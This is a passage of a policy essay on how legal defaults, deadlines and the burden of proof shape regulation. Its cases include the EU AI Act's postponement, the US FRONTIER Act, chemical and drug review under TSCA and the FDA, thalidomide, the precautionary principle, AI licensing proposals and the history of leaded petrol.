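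Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made this demand in June 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline was 9 July 2023.

Before Nauru acted, a country that opposed mining could let the talks go on, but afterwards delay might lead to mining without rules. The two-year provision resembles a hammer clause, but it threatens an activity's opponents with too little regulation, whereas a hammer clause threatens companies with too much. The 1994 agreement also makes approval easy. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's groups of states. If the Council doesn't decide within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

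The deadline passed, and no mining followed. Governments disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliged them to say yes. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules and set itself a new target of 2025, but the Authority entered 2026 without them. The Metals Company did not test the clause by filing an application. About 40 countries now support a pause or ban on deep-sea mining.

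By then the company had found another way to seek approval, through the United States, which never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and the company applied that month. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, combined two stages of the permit process into one, and the company filed a new application for a larger area.

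Nauru's demand put the mining rules at the top of the Authority's agenda, but it could not force agreement, because the consequence of missing the deadline was too unclear to make anyone compromise. Although opponents delayed the international rules, the first commercial mining may happen outside them.

### The EU's postponement

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. Duties for most high-risk uses were set to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into regulated products a year later, both without a further vote.

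The preparations fell behind. The law firm CMS mentions delays in technical standards, official guidance and the establishment of national authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in June 2026 the European Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

The duties that were due to start in August 2026 will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the negotiations had run into September, companies would have been subject to duties that many could not yet have known how to meet.

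EU lawmakers had to change the law to keep companies' obligations roughly as they were. In Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments, people who had to act to prevent a change tended to let it happen. The lawmakers acted, and omission bias was probably never likely to decide the matter, because hardly anyone whose consent was needed preferred the scheduled result. Companies were asking for more time, and the Commission had given lawmakers a specific proposal. Many supporters of the Act could also prefer duties in December 2027 with standards to duties in August 2026 without them.

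The postponement was selective. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI system still applied from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of people without their consent. The approaching deadline may have helped the ban's supporters, since anyone who urgently wanted the delay had a reason to accept the ban.

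The hazardous waste law became stricter when the EPA was late with its standards, whereas the European law's start was pushed back when European bodies were late with theirs. The European arrangement is fairer to companies, which were not responsible for the missing standards, but it gives nobody a strong reason to finish on time. A company that hopes to avoid the duties may even benefit from slow work on the standards.

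Each postponement also makes the next date less credible. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 did so 16 months earlier than necessary, while a competitor that waited lost nothing. Next time, more companies may wait, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for another delay. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the extra time is for policymakers to produce standards, tools and guidelines. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo considers the high-risk duties excessive and wanted lawmakers to change them. Someone who considers them too weak could make the same complaint, because the postponement did not settle what the duties should be.

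### The American bill on state AI laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the override would have ended three years after the bill became law.

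Most of the draft's federal safety rules for AI developers had the same time limit. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and pay for independent audits would both have expired after three years.

If Congress had passed the draft and then done nothing more, developers would have gained for three years, because they would have faced one set of federal duties that no state could have added to. Obernolte and Trahan consider this a benefit for everyone, since companies build a model in one state and people use it in all 50.

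After three years, inaction would have favoured the states. The federal duties would have ended, and states could have regulated AI development again. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably have revived without new votes, because American courts have generally treated an overridden state law as suspended. The Supreme Court took that view of a Louisiana insolvency law in 1886. Developers who wanted to keep a single national standard would have had to go back to Congress, where members could have demanded stronger federal duties in return.

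But the states would have got back laws written for the AI of 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the draft would have done the most harm by blocking the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and its risks harder to deny. He also doubts the override would have stayed within its apparent limits. A court would probably ask whether a state law in effect regulates development, even if it is nominally about something else. On that reading, the override could have covered some rules on chatbots for children.

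Bullock supports a trade in which Congress replaces state laws on particular subjects with stronger federal rules on the same subjects, so he is not defending the status quo. He thinks the federal government can supervise auditors far better than a state can, and that a federal regulator needs years to build up expertise.

The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), comes closer to this. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would override state rules on three subjects that it also regulates: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and reporting of safety incidents. But this narrower override has no end date.

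| If Congress passes the bill and then does nothing | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State powers | Return after three years | Stay limited |
| Federal duties | Main safety duties end after three years | Continue |
| Who needs a new law | Developers who want one national standard | States that want stricter rules on the three subjects |

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their safety measures are adequate, starting a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first such body. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill contains no hammer clause. If the department never issues a licence, the duty never starts, while the limits on state law stay in place. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objects to this gap. It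 expects the market for such assessments to take years to develop.

The objection is good, but it doesn't apply to the whole bill. Starting one year after the bill became law, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, even if the department had licensed nobody. Congress could close most of the remaining gap by delaying the override of state assessment rules until the federal assessments begin. Developers who wanted relief from the state rules would then press the department to issue licences quickly.

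The bill uses expiry dates to limit one federal power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. Each renewal would require a new finding that the danger still exists. Keeping a model suspended for a full year would take a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals (45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days). If officials did nothing, the company could resume work when the order lapsed, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill development would stay paused.

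As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for the committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Bills that have not become law die when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If nobody acts before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a House with a Democratic majority.

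Bullock expects that if the FRONTIER Act fails, the executive branch will go on handling dangerous models case by case, as it did with Anthropic's in June. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without the bill, developers would face unpredictable decisions by officials as well as the written rules, so they may find it more attractive than they would if the written rules were the only alternative.

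### When a date holds

A deadline is most reliable when the people it binds cannot change it, so a hammer clause that binds an agency is more reliable than a promise a legislature makes to itself. The EPA could not amend the 1984 law, so it had to write its standards or let the bans begin. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states, by contrast, could amend the AI Act and did so.

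A statutory deadline binds a legislature only if someone who can block a change prefers the scheduled result to anything the others will offer. The American weapons ban expired because its opponents could block a renewal and wanted the ban to end. In Brussels, 57 members voted against the postponement but could not block it. Those who could block a change must also notice it, and an extension attached to a large aviation bill can pass without most members thinking about spacecraft.

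Deadlines also work better when the consequence of inaction is clear and tolerable. Nauru's deadline failed partly because governments could not agree on what it required. The consequence of Europe's August 2026 deadline was clear but impractical without standards. The December date will probably hold if the standards are ready by mid-2027, because the best argument for another postponement will be gone, but it probably won't if they are late again.

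Legislators can tie a rule to an event instead of a date, such as the completion of standards or a certain number of passenger flights. This avoids starting a duty too early or ending a learning period before anyone has learned anything. But it also gives power to whoever controls the event, as the licensing condition in the FRONTIER Act would. The best protection is probably to start the rule when the event occurs or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

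A three-year override of state AI laws would have been harder to extend than the spaceflight bar. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation from a larger bill. State officials would know the expiry date and have strong reasons to defend it. The danger for them would be that Congress could put a short extension in a government funding bill passed a few days before a shutdown, then do the same the following year.

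## Precaution and the burden of proof

A sunset clause or a deadline determines what happens to a rule when nobody acts. Product laws must also determine what happens to each new product when a regulator does nothing. If a product is permitted by default, a company may make or sell it unless a regulator stops it, whereas a product prohibited by default must first be approved.

The two regimes differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose a company invents a solvent, and nobody knows whether breathing it damages the liver. The company can sell the solvent if the regulator has to show harm before acting, but not if the company has to show safety before selling. The burden of proof falls on whoever has to supply the evidence, and that party loses when there is none.

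The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to depart from the default, but a law can set the two separately. For example, a law might let a company start selling a product if the regulator doesn't object within 90 days, but also let the regulator object simply because the company has done no tests. The product is then permitted by default, but the company carries the burden of proof.

### US chemicals law before and after 2016

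The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. A company could start production 90 days later unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Companies did not have to run any particular safety tests first, and few sent in much test data. If missing information was the only problem, EPA staff "dropped" the chemical from review, as the agency recalled in its *Day 90 Report*, and the company could go ahead.

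Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order, which can require tests or limit how the company makes or uses the chemical. If the agency misses its 90-day deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

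EPA now restricts far more chemicals than it did under the old law. Companies submitted 40,151 notices of new chemicals under that law. Judging by the counts in EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, the agency restricted the chemical in about 4% of cases, through orders agreed with the company. Companies withdrew another 5% of the notices when they faced action. For a further 4%, the agency did not restrict the company's own plans but required notice before anyone put the chemical to certain new uses.

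EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* covers 2,267 reviews completed between the change and April 2025. The agency restricted 44% of these chemicals, allowed 34% without restrictions and barred 1%. Companies withdrew the other 21%. A federal court cancelled nine of the 23 bars.

The new default does not explain all of this. Of the chemicals it decided on, the agency allowed 77% without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 but only 19% in 2023. The statute was the same in both years. The chemicals may have differed somewhat, but officials under two presidents evidently applied the law very differently.

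These statistics count restrictions rather than illnesses, so they can't show how much harm the change prevented. A restriction may protect workers from a dangerous chemical or needlessly limit the use of a harmless one.

### Deadlines and the backlog

GAO found that from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. More than half took over 180 days in each of those years. The agency replies that it hardly ever missed a deadline, because companies voluntarily suspended the 90-day period in almost every case. By its own count, it finished late without a suspension only 22 times in six years. But a company gains little by refusing a suspension, since it can't start production without a finding.

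Suspensions were common before 2016 too. The agency had 334 notices under review on the day the law changed, and companies had suspended the review period for 199 of them. By April 2025, it had 427 under review. Companies were also sending far fewer notices by then, so the queue had grown from about six months' worth of notices at the fiscal 2015 rate to more than two years' worth at the fiscal 2024 rate.

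The backlog has hardly changed since. In fiscal 2025, the agency received 154 of the main type of notice and completed 135, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports 571 cases pending in June 2026, down from 584 in January, including requests for exemptions from full review.

Prohibiting products by default does not have to produce such delays. Under the same law, the EPA finished between 73% and 97% of its reviews of new industrial microbes within 90 days in each full year from 2017 to 2021, though it received only about 20 to 30 of these notices in a typical year. The agency attributes its delays in reviewing other chemicals mainly to a shortage of staff. Before 2016 it made formal findings on about a fifth of submissions, but it then had to make them on every submission with a roughly level budget.

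The staff shortage that kept new chemicals off the market also left risky older ones on sale, because existing chemicals remain permitted by default. GAO says that nobody has evaluated most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on the public list. After 2016, the agency reviewed ten and found that all of them presented an unreasonable risk. By February 2023, it had proposed a rule for only one, a type of asbestos.

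A new chemical may well be safer than the one it would replace, and a slow review then prolongs use of the more harmful one. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays, and some said the delays gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. The auditors did not check every claim, and 19 companies can't represent the whole industry. But the advantage follows from the law, which keeps a new chemical off the market during review while the existing one stays on sale.

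### Who is responsible for the delay

Manufacturers blame the agency. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, says in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) that about 92% of the roughly 450 new chemicals under review in May 2026 had passed the 90-day deadline, and 307 had waited more than a year. It adds that companies now submit fewer new chemicals than before 2016, partly because they can't predict how long a review will take.

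The law may not be the main cause of the decline. The sharpest fall in the main type of notice, from 371 to 178, came between fiscal 2018 and 2019. At the start of fiscal 2019, the agency raised the usual fee from $2,500 to $16,000.

Environmental groups blame the manufacturers for the delays. *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, by the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups, says that all 278 cases that had been delayed for more than a year by April 2025 were waiting for the manufacturer to act. It also says that the old 90-day clock let unsafe chemicals onto the market, including some PFAS, which persist in the environment for a very long time.

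The figure of 278 depends on what counts as waiting for the company. In 125 of these cases, the company had yet to sign an order or take some other step. In the other 153, it was disputing the agency's assessment or negotiating the terms of an order, which involved the agency too. At almost the same date, the EPA itself counted only 136 of its 427 active cases as waiting for the companies. It seems to have counted most of the disputes as its own work.

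Richard Engler, who worked at the EPA for 17 years, spoke about these disputes on behalf of a coalition of manufacturers at a March 2026 hearing (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). He said that missing data was not the main cause of delay, and that the agency restricts nearly every chemical that has any hazard, even if people are unlikely to be exposed to it. By that reasoning, the agency would have to keep steel out of ovens because hot steel burns people. If he is right, more test data would not shorten the queue much, because the two sides disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

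Both houses of Congress considered drafts to change the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2026. The Senate's version would have given familiar types of chemicals a quicker review than novel ones. Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*). Congress postponed the changes and extended the EPA's power to charge fees under the law only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

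If that power lapses, the agency will have less money for reviews, but companies will still need its findings. Budget cuts loosen a regulator's control over products that are permitted by default, but they have the opposite effect when products are prohibited until the regulator approves them. People who want lighter regulation of new chemicals should therefore support hiring more toxicologists at the EPA.

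### The thalidomide clock

American drug law once had a review deadline like the one in the 1976 chemicals law. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, though the agency could extend this period to 180 days.

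In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence of safety was thin. In November, just before the 60-day review period ended, she told the company that its application was incomplete.

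An incomplete application did not count as filed, so a new 60-day period began only when the company sent more material. Kelsey found each new submission inadequate. In February 1961, she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors and pressed for a decision. In November 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States.

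Kelsey could stop the review clock on thalidomide in 1960 because the company had failed to show that the drug was safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, and at the time she could not have. An EPA official with similar doubts about a chemical in 2010 could not have held it back on missing information alone. Both laws had the same default, but only the drug law put the burden of proof on the company.

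Even so, the 1938 law made the public's safety depend on officials repeatedly objecting in time. If Kelsey had been ill that November and nobody had replaced her, the application could have taken effect. The law also let Merrell hand out thalidomide for research without permission, and the company distributed about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors.

In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs, tightened the rules on trials, and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Experts then reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market under the 1938 law, and the FDA concluded that roughly 1,050 were ineffective.

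Part of the old approach survives in the rules for drug trials. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it notifies the FDA, unless the agency orders it to hold off. American law therefore permits trials by default, although it prohibits sales until the FDA approves the drug. This difference makes sense because a trial exposes fewer people and produces the evidence the FDA needs to decide on approval.

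### Deaths from delay

Critics soon argued that the 1962 law caused deaths by keeping good drugs from patients. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. However, the number also fell in other countries, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared American and British medicine in the 1970s, popularised the term "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use. Wardell's estimate of lives saved may still have been roughly right, and other drugs of the same type proved safer. But the case shows how easily people can overlook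 undiscovered harms when they estimate the benefits lost through delay.

Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approval times fell substantially. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

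These figures support the charge that delay kills people, but they also weaken the case for going back to permission by default, because the FDA removed much of the delay by hiring staff while keeping its power to refuse drugs.

### Comparing the two errors

A regulator can make two kinds of error, allowing a harmful product or keeping out a safe one. Suppose 5% of new products are harmful and each safe one is worth 10 to society. If a harmful product costs H, the average value of letting every product onto the market without review is:

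0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × H = 9.5 − 0.05H

Permitting every product without review has an expected net benefit of zero when H, the harm done by a harmful product, is 190. If H is lower, permitting everything is better than prohibiting everything. For example, when a harmful product does ten times as much damage as a safe one does good, the expected net benefit is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 per product.

Now suppose a regulator reviews each product and catches all the harmful ones, but the delay and the tests reduce the value of a safe product from 10 to 8. The average value is 0.95 × 8, or 7.6.

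| Policy | Harmful product costs 20 | Costs 100 | Costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything without review | 8.5 | 4.5 | −15.5 |
| Review everything first | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Prohibit everything and never review | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing products before sale is better than permitting them all once a harmful product costs more than 38. A legislature can use this threshold to decide whether review is worthwhile, and the higher threshold of 190 to decide what should happen to products that nobody will review. At a cost of 100, the best policy is to review products before sale, but if the regulator has no staff and never will, it would be better to permit them all.

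The figure of 38 depends on how accurate and how fast the review is, so a slow review can make an otherwise sensible rule a bad one. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful products and rejects a tenth of the safe ones, the figure rises to about 67. If the reviewer makes no errors but the delay uses up 8 of the 10 instead of 2, it rises to 152.

The share of harmful products matters just as much. Permitting everything would break even at 990 if the share were 1% instead of 5%, and at 40 if it were 20%. The default may change this share. Companies that must prove safety have more reason to abandon dubious products early, but they may also abandon safe ones that would not earn enough to pay for the tests.

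### The precautionary principle

These calculations require someone to estimate the harm and its probability, which is often impossible for a new technology. The precautionary principle offers guidance for such cases, but people use the name for at least two different ideas.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out a bad excuse for inaction but doesn't require anyone to act, and it is compatible with either default.

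The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. It says that when an activity threatens harm, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established the causes, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Applied to products, this rule would prohibit each one until its proponents had shown that it was safe.

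In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids every option, including inaction. Banning a drug threatens the patients the drug would have cured. Refusing to build nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. If a threat of harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both the drug and the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often those that are new or that come from action.

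Defenders have responded by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) would apply it only if three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. They should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein himself supports a limited principle of this kind for catastrophes.

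In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel adds a consistency test. Anyone who uses the principle to justify a precaution must check that the same version, with the same standard of evidence, doesn't also rule out that precaution. Suppose a regulator bans a pesticide because there is some evidence that it causes cancer. The regulator can't use the principle to justify the ban if there is equally good evidence that the ban would cause a famine, but can if the ban would only make apples slightly more expensive.

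These replies show that the principle need not contradict itself, but advanced AI remains a hard case. People who fear that AI could kill everyone can meet Gardiner's first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because supporters of rapid development expect enormous gains, such as cures for people who are now dying. Steel's test raises a similar difficulty. If a plausible path to catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, someone can ask whether the ban might plausibly leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI would have stopped. To pass the test, supporters of a ban need to argue that the catastrophe they fear is more likely or worse, which means comparing risks much as Sunstein recommends.

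The strong version of the precautionary principle makes more sense as a rule about evidence than as a rule about what to do. Under this reading, companies must provide evidence of safety, and a regulator can accept evidence that falls short of certainty. Sunstein's objection still applies to the delay, since patients may die while a company collects its evidence. But that harm can be weighed against the rule's benefits, and a legislature can reduce it by funding quicker reviews.

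### Blocking or licensing AI models

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced AI models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work similarly to the bill.

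Under a licensing law, the company would have to wait for approval. The MONITOR Act would apply this rule to releases, and the Sanders and Casar bill would eventually apply it to advanced development. A third option, similar to the drug law of 1938, would be to make the 30-day government access in the June executive order compulsory and let companies release their models when the 30 days end.

| If officials have not finished testing a model | What happens |
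|---|---|
| Power to block | The company may release it, unless officials can justify a block on the evidence they have |
| Compulsory 30-day wait | The company may release it on day 31, unless officials can stop the clock |
| Licence | The company may not release it |

A power to block works well when officials learn of the danger in time and can prove it. AI makes both difficult, because the developer has the model, the test results and most of the people who understand them. If a court demands strong evidence of danger, a developer could benefit from testing less. One way to prevent this is to let officials block a model for inadequate testing, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, has said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

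It also matters whether officials can correct a mistake. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off, so a block that comes a week late may still prevent most of the harm. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), people will already have made copies that officials can't recall. The case for requiring approval first is therefore much stronger for published weights.

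The main argument against licensing is that it causes delay. If an AI licensing office had a backlog like the EPA's, with more than two years' worth of cases, most models would be obsolete before it approved them. But few companies build the most advanced models, so the office might have only a few dozen cases a year, closer to the number of notices the EPA receives for microbes than for chemicals. It could keep up if Congress paid for enough skilled staff. If a later Congress cut its budget, the licensing law would in effect ban new models, even though Congress had never voted for a ban.

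Requiring a licence only for release would leave a gap like the one that let Merrell hand out thalidomide tablets for research. While waiting for approval, a developer could use the model inside the company or give it to many "testing partners". Legislators who worry about what models do before release would have to require a licence for training or internal use as well.

### Unfinished tests in company safety policies

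AI companies also set defaults for themselves. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the company had to treat a new model as though it had crossed certain danger thresholds unless it could show that the model was safely below them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, although the company had not concluded that it would.

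In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT Agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for models with "High" capability in biology.

In both cases, doubt about the model's abilities led to release with restrictions. The EPA usually treats new chemicals the same way. This compromise is sensible if the restrictions work. But if a company is also unsure whether its safeguards would stop a determined user, restricting the model doesn't remove the doubt.

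Outsiders can rarely check whether a company finished its tests. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said it had tested the model, but it didn't publish the model's safety document until about three weeks later, so the public had to rely on Google's statement until then.

Companies can also change these defaults on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy, dropping an earlier promise to hold back models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. California's S.B. 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

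## Historical cases of technologies governed by inaction

Like AI companies, the makers of leaded petrol set their own default. In 1925, they promised to stop selling the fuel if anyone showed that it endangered the public. No federal law held them to this promise, and American drivers could still buy leaded petrol in the early 1990s.

Historians cannot rerun a government's decision with a different default, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did when they asked students how to invest an imaginary inheritance, so they can rarely prove that the government was biased. But records often show who gained from inaction, what reasons officials gave for it, and whether anyone reconsidered when the facts changed. This evidence helps distinguish bias from self-interest and from reasoned decisions.

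### Leaded petrol

Knocking, a form of uncontrolled combustion, limited the power of early car engines. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol would stop it. They already knew of other additives that worked, including ethyl alcohol, but lead was cheap and promised large profits, as Kovarik (2005) explains in *Ethyl*. Thomas Midgley, who managed the research, expected it to earn 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the American market, or about $36 million a year. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

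Lead was a well-known poison, and by May 1925 the petrol additive tetraethyl lead had killed between 11 and 15 of the workers who handled it in concentrated form, according to differing counts. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had banned sales of leaded petrol. The company that sold the additive suspended all sales that month, and two weeks later the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day conference of industry, labour and public health experts.

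The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records Surgeon General Hugh Cumming's statement that no federal law let his agency restrict a substance such as leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful. States and cities had that power. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted Congress to give a federal agency the same power, and pointed out that officials already had it over food. Because Congress had not done so, leaded petrol was permitted by default wherever a state or city had not banned it.

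The conference also had to consider what to do while nobody knew whether the exhaust was harmful. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the Ethyl Corporation, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an "actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, contrasts this with a proposal from a New York doctor called Touart. Because leaded petrol was under suspicion, Touart thought the company should withhold it until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

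Kehoe's and Touart's rules put the burden of proof on opposite sides, and in 1925 most of the evidence was missing. Henderson calculated that someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy New York traffic might inhale half a milligram of lead a day, half the daily dose that one authority thought would almost certainly cause poisoning. The company could reply that motorists had used leaded petrol for two years without a confirmed case among the public. But lead builds up slowly in the body, and Henderson doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case.

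New York's state health commissioner and a Columbia University professor proposed that a committee of experts study the question and that sales stop until it reported. A Pennsylvania official wanted to remove the call to stop sales, arguing that the committee could not study the effects of a product that nobody was selling. The company's representatives said that they had already stopped selling it and strongly objected to the conference telling them to. Everyone eventually agreed to a resolution that set up the committee and praised the company's decision to suspend sales "temporarily". The suspension had the same practical effect as a ban that summer, but the company could end it whenever it chose.

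The committee of Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) had about seven months for its study. Its January 1926 report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. The committee admitted that it had studied a small number of people for a short time, and warned that widespread use of leaded petrol might cause chronic disease that its study could not have detected. It therefore insisted that the investigation continue and asked for public money to pay for it.

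The company resumed sales that year. According to Nriagu, the Public Health Service paid for no more studies and accepted Kehoe's advice that the industry should fund them instead.

The 1926 report was a reasoned decision, though it was based on thin evidence. It can make sense to sell a useful product while studying its effects, as long as someone does the research and mistakes can be undone. Neither condition held. Lead stays in the soil for decades, and its damage to a child's brain is often permanent. The committee also had no way to enforce its request for more research. If permission to sell leaded petrol had expired after five years without a new public study, the company would have had a strong reason to want one.

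### Who collected the evidence on lead

For about 40 years, most research on lead and public health came from Robert Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the industry had built and equipped. Kehoe was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. The European Environment Agency reports that there was virtually no independent research for several decades after leaded petrol went on sale.

Kehoe's rule required critics to produce evidence of harm, but the company they were criticising paid for most of the research. Kovarik reports that one member of the 1926 committee was already relying on an Ethyl laboratory test to estimate the public's exposure. In that test, 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured the air of American cities in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.

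Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body could get rid of it as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults. He supported the first claim by finding lead in people who had no contact with the industry. But those people were also exposed to lead from pipes, paint, pottery and car exhausts, so he had treated a typical level of lead as a natural one.

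Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, noticed the error while trying to work out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, his clothes and even his hair kept contaminating the samples. In 1965, he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they naturally would. Kovarik says that Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job over this work, because people from the oil industry sat on his institute's board of visitors.

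Patterson and later researchers weakened Kehoe's case, but leaded petrol declined partly because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. General Motors wanted to make these cuts with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company now had a reason to want unleaded petrol. It also no longer had a stake in the additive, because it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

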